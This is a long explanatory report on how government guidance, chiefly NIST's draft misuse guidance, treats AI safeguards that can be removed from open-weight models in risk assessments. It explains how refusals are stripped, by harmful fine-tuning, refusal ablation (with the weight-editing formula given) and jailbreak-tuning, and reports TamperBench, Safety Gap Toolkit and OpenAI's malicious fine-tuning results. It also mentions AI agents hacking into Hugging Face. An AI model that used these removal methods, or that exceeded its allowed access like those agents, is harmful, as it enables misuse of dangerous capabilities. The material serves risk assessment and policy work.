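# How government guidance and regulation treat removable safeguards in AI risk assessment

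## Background: how safeguards are added to AI models and how they are removed

Developers of advanced AI models add safeguards to stop people from using the models to do harm. Examples include training a chatbot to decline questions about making nerve agents and closing the account of a customer who keeps asking. Governments increasingly expect developers to assess the risk of misuse before they release a model, and the result depends a good deal on how much protection the assessment assumes the safeguards provide. Many safeguards are removable, meaning that a person with a copy of the model can disable them for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. A law or guideline on risk assessment can therefore call for an assessment of the model either as the developer runs it or with those safeguards removed.

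### Weights, refusal training and fine-tuning

A modern general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly wherever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result is a file containing billions of weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and change its weights.

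The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Refusal training comes afterwards and needs much less computing power. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers also collect jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and train the model to resist them.

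Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which the glossary of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines as adjusting the parameters (weights) of an already trained model by training it on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while a developer who wants a model to refuse requests fine-tunes it on examples of refusals. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so someone who can train the model further can change those weights to undo it. Refusal training also leaves the knowledge of chemistry in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

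### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Suppose a customer asks such a service for help with a dangerous pathogen. The company may already have checked who the customer is. A separate program, called a filter, examines the request and may block it before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model may refuse because of its refusal training. If the model complies, another filter examines the answer before the customer sees it. Monitoring software may flag the exchange for a human reviewer, who can close the account.

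Of these measures, only refusal is built into the model's weights. The others are outer safeguards, which work because the company controls the machines the model runs on. Companies add them because refusal training sometimes fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public, and although attackers now succeed less often than they did, their success rate is still fairly high.

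Developers can also filter the training data. If they remove virology papers, the model learns less virology, and nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available for models with public weights. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. However, a user can supply the missing papers along with the question, or connect the model to a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work when developers remove whole fields of science but to work poorly on niche topics, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, an open-weight model family from OpenAI, was ineffective. Of the safeguards built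 into the model itself, filtering still has the strongest case for not being classed as easily removable.

### Why a person with the weights can remove both layers

The outer layer of safeguards is the first to be removed, and removing it takes no skill. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs them on their own computer or a rented one, with software they choose, and can leave out the developer's filters because these are separate programs. The developer has no account to check or close and receives no record of the conversation. Casper and colleagues see value in releasing filters alongside a model's weights but describe them as trivial for anyone with the weights to disable.

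Removing refusal training takes modest effort. Someone with access to the model's weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, or edit the weights directly, until the refusals stop. Researchers have built defences against this, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these defences. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

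Casper and colleagues think that, even with better techniques, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. In their view, tamper resistance (the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights) can at most make removal expensive. That would still be useful, because if removal cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch, the safeguard would no longer be removable in any sense that matters to a risk assessment.

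Jailbreaks are a separate problem because they leave the model's weights unchanged. They also work on closed models, whose developers can respond with a new filter or more training. A change to the weights stays in the altered copy, so everyone who later uses that copy gets a model that complies with harmful requests without a jailbreak.

It is less clear how many people could take advantage of this. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also observe that a professional team needs to remove a model's safeguards only once and can then publish the result for people with no relevant skill to download. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models that somebody has fine-tuned to disable safeguards in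 the thousands. Anyone who downloads a modified copy of one of the largest models still needs the machines to run it or somebody willing to host it, so computing power remains a barrier. That barrier mostly disappears for a model that fits on a single ordinary computer.

Some people who want a model without these restrictions have good reasons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Those models' safeguards wrongly classified the analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

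### Why a developer cannot recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI gave up the ability to withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way when it published the model's weights that August. Casper and colleagues, who draw the comparison, count over 3 million downloads of the model a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have.

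Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined user will look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but this helps only the people who install it, and someone who wants the flaw will not. These limits make everything the developer does before release matter more, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the moment when weights become public as the critical boundary.

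A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, even if the release turns out to have been a mistake. If it keeps the weights closed, it can still publish them next year. Should that caution prove unnecessary, the result is a year without the considerable benefits of openness, which include independent research, use on private data, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect.

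### Three situations for a risk assessment

An official document about misuse may deal with a closed model used through its developer's service, an open-weight model, or a closed model whose weights somebody has stolen. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft distinguishes weight theft from misuse by customers. It calls breaking in to obtain a model "unauthorized access" and jailbreaking a model through a legitimate account "unauthorized use".

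According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. But closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them attractive to thieves, and AI data centres may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would be in much the same technical position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. One difference is that a thief may keep the weights secret, so that fewer people can misuse them. The developer also may not know about the theft, and may have relied heavily on filters and monitoring because it expected the model never to run without them.

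| Safeguard | Closed model used through its service | Open-weight model | Closed model with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Work, imperfectly | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them | Work only if the thief keeps them |
| Monitoring, account checks and bans | Work, imperfectly | Absent from copies that other people run | Absent |
| Refusal training | Works, though jailbreaks can defeat it | Comes with the weights; the holder can train it away | Comes with the weights; the thief can train it away |
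| Filtering of the training data | Works where the filtering was effective | Largely survives fine-tuning; the holder can supply the missing material | Largely survives fine-tuning; the thief can supply the missing material |
| Correction or withdrawal by the developer | Possible | Impossible for existing copies | Impossible |

The columns overlap in practice. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override the model's safeguards this way even though the weights never leave the company. A model can also move from one column to another. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access through its service, and finally published the full weights. An assessment that was accurate before the weights were published would have been out of date afterward.

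### The kinds of official text, and their verbs

What a developer must do depends partly on whether a document is legally binding. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is binding, as is California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) is voluntary, but it offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who don't sign it must show compliance another way.

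Voluntary guidance has no such statute behind it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk* for public comment, and NIST announced it as a set of "voluntary best practices". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is also non-binding. Government institutes also issue technical publications, such as the UK AI Security Institute's review of methods for open-weight models, that can teach developers how to run a test but don't require them to run it.

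The verb in a provision also affects what a developer has to do. For example, a provision might cover testing a model after removing its refusal training. If a statute uses *must*, a developer that skips the test is in breach. If guidance uses *should*, the test is expected practice, but a developer can depart from it, ideally with reasons. If the verb is *consider*, the developer complies by thinking about the test, even if it then decides not to run it.

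The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the weaker forms throughout. Its draft has seven objectives that organisations "should aim to meet". Under each objective, the institute suggests practices and recommendations, and it warns that these may not suit every case. Some recommendations are plain instructions, such as to establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them. Others start with "consider". One of these is to consider offering a model through a service, to learn about its effects, before making the weights available. A developer could follow this recommendation and still publish the weights without offering the service first.

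Strong wording has little effect in a document without authority. Tse and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models "must" reason about the whole range of altered versions that may follow a release, but this creates no legal duty. A "should" in a code used to show compliance with a law may well have more effect.

A model may refuse nearly every request about pathogens when people use it through the company's service, yet answer nearly all of them after a little fine-tuning. A risk assessment could accurately report either result. Tse and colleagues would decide which to report by how the developer releases the model. They accept that a developer can assess a closed model as it intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but they want an open-weight model assessed for the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning. That division is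 reasonable as long as the closed model's weights stay private. It is also only a proposal, so a developer has to look in the laws, codes and guidance to find out which version of the model its risk assessment must describe.

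## What it means to assess a model with its safeguards removed

A tester can measure what a model could do for someone who wants to misuse it in several ways. They can look for prompts that get past the model's refusals without changing its weights. They can also train the refusals away, or go further and train the model to be better at the dangerous task. The same model can score very differently on these tests, so an official text that asks only for testing "without safeguards" leaves the developer a lot of choice in how to test.

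### Four test conditions

The model as shipped is the version the public receives, with its refusal training intact and the developer's normal settings. For a closed model, it also includes the filters and monitoring around the weights. To test this version, the tester asks directly for something dangerous and records the answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, notes that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm in roughly this way, by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts.

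Testing under jailbreak uses the same weights and changes only the input. The tester might present the request as fiction, or write the first words of the answer for the model to continue. The score depends heavily on the tester's skill, since a tester who fails to find a good jailbreak will rate the same model as safer than one who succeeds.

A helpful-only model follows instructions whether or not they are harmful. The developer can save a copy of the model before refusal training or remove the refusals from the finished model. Either way, the aim is to stop the model from refusing without changing its abilities. Testers also don't have to find a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

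Hostile fine-tuning goes beyond removing refusals. The tester trains the model on material from the dangerous field, gives it tools such as a web browser, and tries to get the highest score possible. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. The resulting model may do tasks that the helpful-only version can't, so its score can reflect abilities the released model never had.

Evaluators use the word elicitation for trying to bring out everything a model can do, and the four conditions involve increasing amounts of it. A safeguards-removed assessment strictly needs only the helpful-only model. Evaluators who use hostile fine-tuning also assume that an attacker will improve the model as well as remove its safeguards. This is fair for open weights, because a person who can train away the refusals can also train in new skills if they have the data.

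Some attacks fall between these conditions. A person who runs the weights can suppress refusals without changing the weights or the prompt, by altering the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing safeguards only against harmful fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can use methods like this one, which take fewer resources. In a risk assessment, these attacks belong with the helpful-only model, because they require the weights and aim to unlock abilities the model already has.

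### Refusal rates and capability scores

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and a capability score is the share of tasks that it gets right. A model that knows no virology could agree to every request, giving it a refusal rate of zero, and still be of little use to somebody trying to grow a virus. If a model with expert knowledge declines every request, its refusal rate of 100% doesn't show how much it would help once somebody had trained the refusals away.

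Many tests do not distinguish between refusal and lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues used Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but a model with no knowledge of biology would also have scored zero. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It asked OpenAI to provide refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and to attribute each failure to either refusal or lack of ability.

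*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's dangerous knowledge and its willingness to share it with separate sets of questions. For knowledge, it used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The individual questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To get an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse, it compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the first piece of its answer and took the highest. For willingness, it used its own set of 1,111 openly dangerous questions, such as how best to spread a particular bacterium as a weapon.

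Even willingness is hard to measure, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automatic graders on the same fine-tuned models, one that measures harmful content and one that measures compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training, with harmfulness falling while compliance rose overall. A developer could have described that model as getting safer or less safe, depending on the grader.

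### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on hazardous biology tasks and has decided not to publish the model's weights if it can complete more than 50% of the tasks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test condition | Score (invented) | Against a limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 4% | Below |
| Helpful-only (refusals removed) | 55% | Above |
| After hostile fine-tuning | 63% | Above |

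If the developer tests the model as shipped, it scores about 4%, far enough below the threshold that the developer publishes the weights. But a model can score that low by attempting about 7% of the tasks and getting 55% of those right. Once its refusals are removed, it attempts nearly all the tasks and scores 55%, although it has learned nothing new. Hostile fine-tuning then adds real skill and raises the score to 63%. Of the 59-point increase, 51 points come from willingness to attempt the tasks and only eight from greater ability.

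A jailbroken model would probably score between 4% and 55%, depending on how good the jailbreak was, so the result could fall on either side of the limit. Testing the helpful-only model leads to the same verdict here as testing a model after hostile fine-tuning, but the verdicts would differ if the limit were 60%. A developer that tested only the helpful-only model would then publish weights that an attacker with the right training data could fine-tune to exceed the limit.

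A second model might also score 4% as shipped, but 12% with refusals removed and 15% after hostile fine-tuning. It would pass in every condition. The as-shipped score can't distinguish this model from the first, although they are very different candidates for publishing weights.

Test scores are also subject to statistical noise. If the test has only 100 tasks, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the developer can't be confident that the true figure exceeds 50%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about three points. The gap between 4% and 55% is too large to be noise with either number of tasks, but the gap between 55% and 63% may not be.

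### How much ability refusal training hides

The Safety Gap Toolkit is free software that removes a model's refusals and measures the model before and after. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, built it because they found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were running such tests. As far as they could tell in July 2025, Meta and Alibaba had tested only versions with the safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

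The researchers tested the toolkit on Meta's Llama-3 family, from one billion to 405 billion weights, and on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. In one experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, on subjects such as market manipulation and designing a weapon for an assassination. To estimate what they call effective dangerous capability, they multiplied the model's accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with the dangerous questions. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate with the safeguards in place and with them removed.

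The table gives the biology results for Llama-3 before and after fine-tuning on the 51 examples. The last column is a separate score for the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions. The products are calculated here from the rounded scores that Dombrowski and colleagues published.

| Model | WMDP accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Quality of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
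| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 80% → 58% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 89% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 97% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 97% → 92% |

Fine-tuning barely changes accuracy, so the refusal training had left the knowledge in place. Before fine-tuning, the largest model looks about as safe as the smallest, but afterwards its score is twice as high. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would see almost no increase in risk from a model that fits on a phone to one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

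The researchers also used refusal ablation, which needs no training. They recorded the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. The result is a direction, *r*, in the space of the model's internal activity that goes with refusing. They then edited every table of weights *W* that writes into the model's main internal channel:

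W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

The subtracted term is the part of *W* whose output lies along *r*, so the edited model can no longer produce that signal. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance with the biology questions rose from 0% to 98%, while accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

The toolkit also measures the accidental loss of refusals that Tse and colleagues pointed to. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 or 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of which explicitly refused harmful requests. The eight-billion-weight Llama's compliance with harmful requests still rose to 74% after 50 examples and 86% after 1,000.

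Dombrowski and colleagues present the product as a proxy, and it is a rough one. WMDP questions have four choices, so guessing alone scores 25%, and knowing what each viral protein does is not the same as being able to grow the virus. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. If it is less accurate, the product overstates the danger. The toolkit gives better evidence of how much the refusals were holding back than of how dangerous any of these models is in absolute terms. It also can't show what hostile fine-tuning would add, because it removes refusals without training the models in biology.

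### How much ability hostile fine-tuning adds

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assessed the model under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. The framework has a level called High, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the default model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for High in any category. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High.

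Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, a good training setup and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first made a helpful-only version of the model by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals dropped to nearly 0%, and with some mild tuning the model kept its scores on general science questions.

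For biology, they continued training gpt-oss with a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets. They had found early on that the model was furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

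The biology training greatly improved the model's scores on some tests. On Gryphon Free Response, its score rose from zero to above the expert baseline of about 20%. But on finding errors in protocols, it remained below the expert baseline of 54%. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than the helpful-only o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. The two models scored about the same on average across four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

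Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the removal of refusals and the browsing tool. This fits the invented example, where most of the difference comes from the model no longer refusing. Describing the whole gain as the result of "fine-tuning" could mislead, since some of it came from letting the model look things up.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, testing the model as released gave nearly the same result as testing it after hostile fine-tuning. The released model never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any further ability. Fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored 0% unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, which training on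 a few hundred more puzzles did little to fix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights, which shows that a developer can run a demanding worst-case test and still release an open-weight model.

Outsiders can't fully check the verdict, however, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. METR asked for clear criteria and a justification for them. OpenAI replied that the decision is a "holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. In the worked example, this would be like seeing the 63% but not the 50%. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of those METR considered urgent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI had to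 approve the published text, and the review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their datasets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several AI agents divide the work. They also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Doing so might have raised the scores further.

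### Whether removal damages the model

Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, which would make a helpful-only version less of a threat than its compliance rate suggests. The last column of the Llama table shows that the damage depends on the method. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples lowered the quality of harmless answers by 23 points in the eight-billion-weight model, though by only five points in the largest. Refusal ablation did almost no damage. The eight-billion-weight model went from 93% to 92%, and the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 from 97% to 98%. An attacker who cares about quality can therefore choose ablation.

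For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the safeguards of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways, including full fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and interference with the model's internal activity. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different training settings. They kept the version with the most harmful answers among those that had lost no more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

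StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker builds jailbreaks into the fine-tuning data, produced the highest score for 14 of the models.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and simply maximised harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of one Qwen model with eight billion weights from 59% to 18%. The damaged model would agree to almost anything but probably wouldn't be much help. A tester who looks only at compliance can therefore overstate the risk. A tester who fine-tunes carelessly, sees the model's abilities collapse and concludes that it is safe without its refusals will understate the risk. Reporting both compliance and ability scores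 for the same altered copy avoids these mistakes.

Low scores also need care, because they can reflect weaker answers rather than better resistance to tampering. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the version with eight billion weights, but the two refused about equally often after the attacks. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

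The sample included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Most did no better than the ordinary version. One, called TAR, cut the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. That drop was larger than the attackers were allowed to cause. Part of it came from TAR failing to give its answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

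The University of Waterloo (2026), in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’*, presented the findings as evidence about leading open-weight models. This goes further than the evidence supports, since the 21 models have at most about eight billion weights each, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size alone seems to offer little protection. They did not study models whose main safeguard is missing knowledge. Answers also score higher on StrongREJECT if they sound convincing, but a convincing recipe may not work. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than success on a difficult laboratory or hacking task.

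### How strong an attacker the tester imagines

The result of any of these tests depends on the attacker's assumed resources. Hossain and colleagues showed this by limiting one of their own attacks to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. Against this weaker attack, a defence called Booster, once tuned for the purpose, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence they tuned this way kept any model's score below 0.82. A developer could therefore accurately report that Booster worked or that it failed, depending on the attacker it assumed.

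The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws on their own machines, but much less so against a live system, where hundreds of failures would attract attention.

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, but *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing models' tamper resistance, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single measure. This can show how quickly a safeguard fails, which helps estimate how much effort an attacker would need to remove it. A single measurement at the end might show only that the safeguard was gone.

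None of the three main studies covers the strongest attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 harmful examples and eight high-end chips, and Hossain and colleagues used mostly small models. OpenAI's imagined attacker had far more money, but METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with greater resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining, and OpenAI's test did not cover that case.

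## Risk before and after safeguards in NIST's misuse guidance

A developer can estimate how much harm a model could do without safeguards, then subtract the harm its safeguards should prevent to get the residual risk. Tests on a helpful-only model, or on a model after hostile fine-tuning, inform the estimate of risk without safeguards. The residual risk also depends on how much misuse will involve copies of the model that still have their safeguards.

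The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk* (NIST AI 800-1) includes an example of estimating risk before safeguards in its cyber appendix. Suppose a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If attacks of this kind already cause harm *B* in a year, the model adds 0.25*B*, and the guidance concerns only this added risk. The institute warns that the true relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because the extra targets may be harder to break into and cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

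Two more numbers extend the example to safeguards. Let *s* be the share of misuse that the safeguards stop when they are in place, and *k* the share of attempted misuse that goes through copies that still have them. Then:

residual risk = 0.25*B* × (1 − *s* × *k*)

Suppose *s* is 90%. For a closed model, *k* is 100% as long as nobody steals the weights, and the residual risk is 0.025*B*. If the developer publishes the weights and half of the misuse moves to copies without safeguards, the residual risk rises to about 0.14*B*. If all of it moves, the residual risk is 0.25*B*, the same as with no safeguards. These values of *s* and *k* are invented. A developer that gives full credit to an open-weight model's refusal training is in effect assuming that *k* is 100%.

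### Which models the guidance covers

The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs, or "could be easily modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. The glossary adds that models meet the definition even if they reach users with technical safeguards against the unsafe capabilities.

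Refusal training therefore can't exempt a model from the guidance. A model with sufficiently dangerous knowledge of biology is covered even if it refuses to share that knowledge. But the definition determines only which models the guidance covers. A developer could accept that its model is dual-use and still rate the risk as low because the model refuses harmful requests.

The minimum size leaves out many models that people can run on an ordinary computer. None of the 21 small models in the main TamperBench comparison would meet it, although their safeguards were easy to remove. The institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models.

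The definition is also vague about what counts as "high levels of performance". In their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the conditions on size and training method. They thought that few of these models, if any, posed serious risks at the time. They found the performance condition unclear and suggested listing some models as likely to be covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The institute did not change the definition.

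### Measuring what the model can do

Practice 4.1 covers testing for dangerous abilities before release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to maximise the model's performance on these tests by adjusting prompts, improving the software around the model, fine-tuning it, or using other means. If an attacker could put more effort or resources into this than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the gap when interpreting the results. Neither recommendation starts with "consider".

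Read strictly, this recommendation implies testing the model with its refusals removed, because a model scores nothing on questions it refuses to answer. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on biology questions, and a developer that stopped there would not have maximised the model's performance. However, the institute lists fine-tuning as only one of several methods and doesn't mention refusals under this practice. A developer could improve its prompts, get a slightly higher score and claim to have followed the recommendation.

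In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute is more specific about attackers and suggests judging them by factors such as whether they could steal the weights, fine-tune the model on private data and get around its safeguards. It also suggests testing in several ways and leaning towards caution when the results conflict, so that developers don't wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the earlier worked example, this advice would favour the score without refusals.

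In the cyber appendix, the institute gives more practical detail on elicitation, which aims to test the model about as effectively as an attacker could use it. Evaluators can try different set-ups on practice tasks kept separate from the real test, read the records of failed attempts to find what went wrong, and give the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger. They can also estimate how much users will improve the model's performance after release and include that in the assessment. The institute concedes that evaluators with limited time cannot reproduce the experimenting that attackers and the wider security community will do once they have the model.

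The elicitation advice in the cyber appendix doesn't cover refusals either, but the omission matters less there. A request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from a programmer who will fix them or a criminal who will exploit them, and an attacker can present a phishing email as ordinary business outreach. Developers can't refuse all such requests without blocking legitimate work, so the institute advises combining refusals with other measures. Two of the main measures, monitoring accounts and vetting users, depend on people reaching the model through a service. A cyber model may therefore score about the same with and without its refusal training, as gpt-oss did, and still become much riskier when its developer publishes the weights, because the safeguards that depend on the service no longer apply.

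### Testing the safeguards

Under Practice 4.2, a red team (testers who play the attacker) tries to get past the safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from limited use through a service to direct access to the code and parameters, and then determine the lowest level at which the red team succeeds.

Red-teaming a model both through the developer's service and with direct access to the weights could be very useful for deciding how to release it. If the red team fails through the service but succeeds with the weights, the developer has a reason to offer the service and keep the weights private. If the red team fails even with the weights, the developer has some evidence that publishing them is acceptable. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss-120b. If the red team succeeds through the service, it has shown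 that the safeguards fail even where the developer controls everything around the model.

The next recommendation comes closest to naming a safeguards-removed assessment. It says developers should "consider" testing the model at different levels, such as "the model without safeguards", the model with them, and the model inside a larger system. A developer that ran all these tests could see how much protection each layer adds. But the institute doesn't explain how the result without safeguards should affect the release decision. The recommendation also appears among advice on testing safeguards, so a developer could treat that result as a baseline for measuring them and leave it out of its final estimate of risk.

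The institute also asks developers to consider whether methods of bypassing safeguards may become public, and whether they could quickly fix the flaws those methods exploit. Developers can't do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Deciding whether to release

In Practices 5.1 to 5.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute moves from testing to the release decision. Under these practices, developers choose safeguards in proportion to the risk and gather evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them. They then assess the residual risk with those safeguards in place, considering how many people the release would reach and what level of access it would give them. If they can't manage the risk adequately, they decide whether to change or delay the release. They can also record why they judged the risk to be within the tolerance their organisation set for itself.

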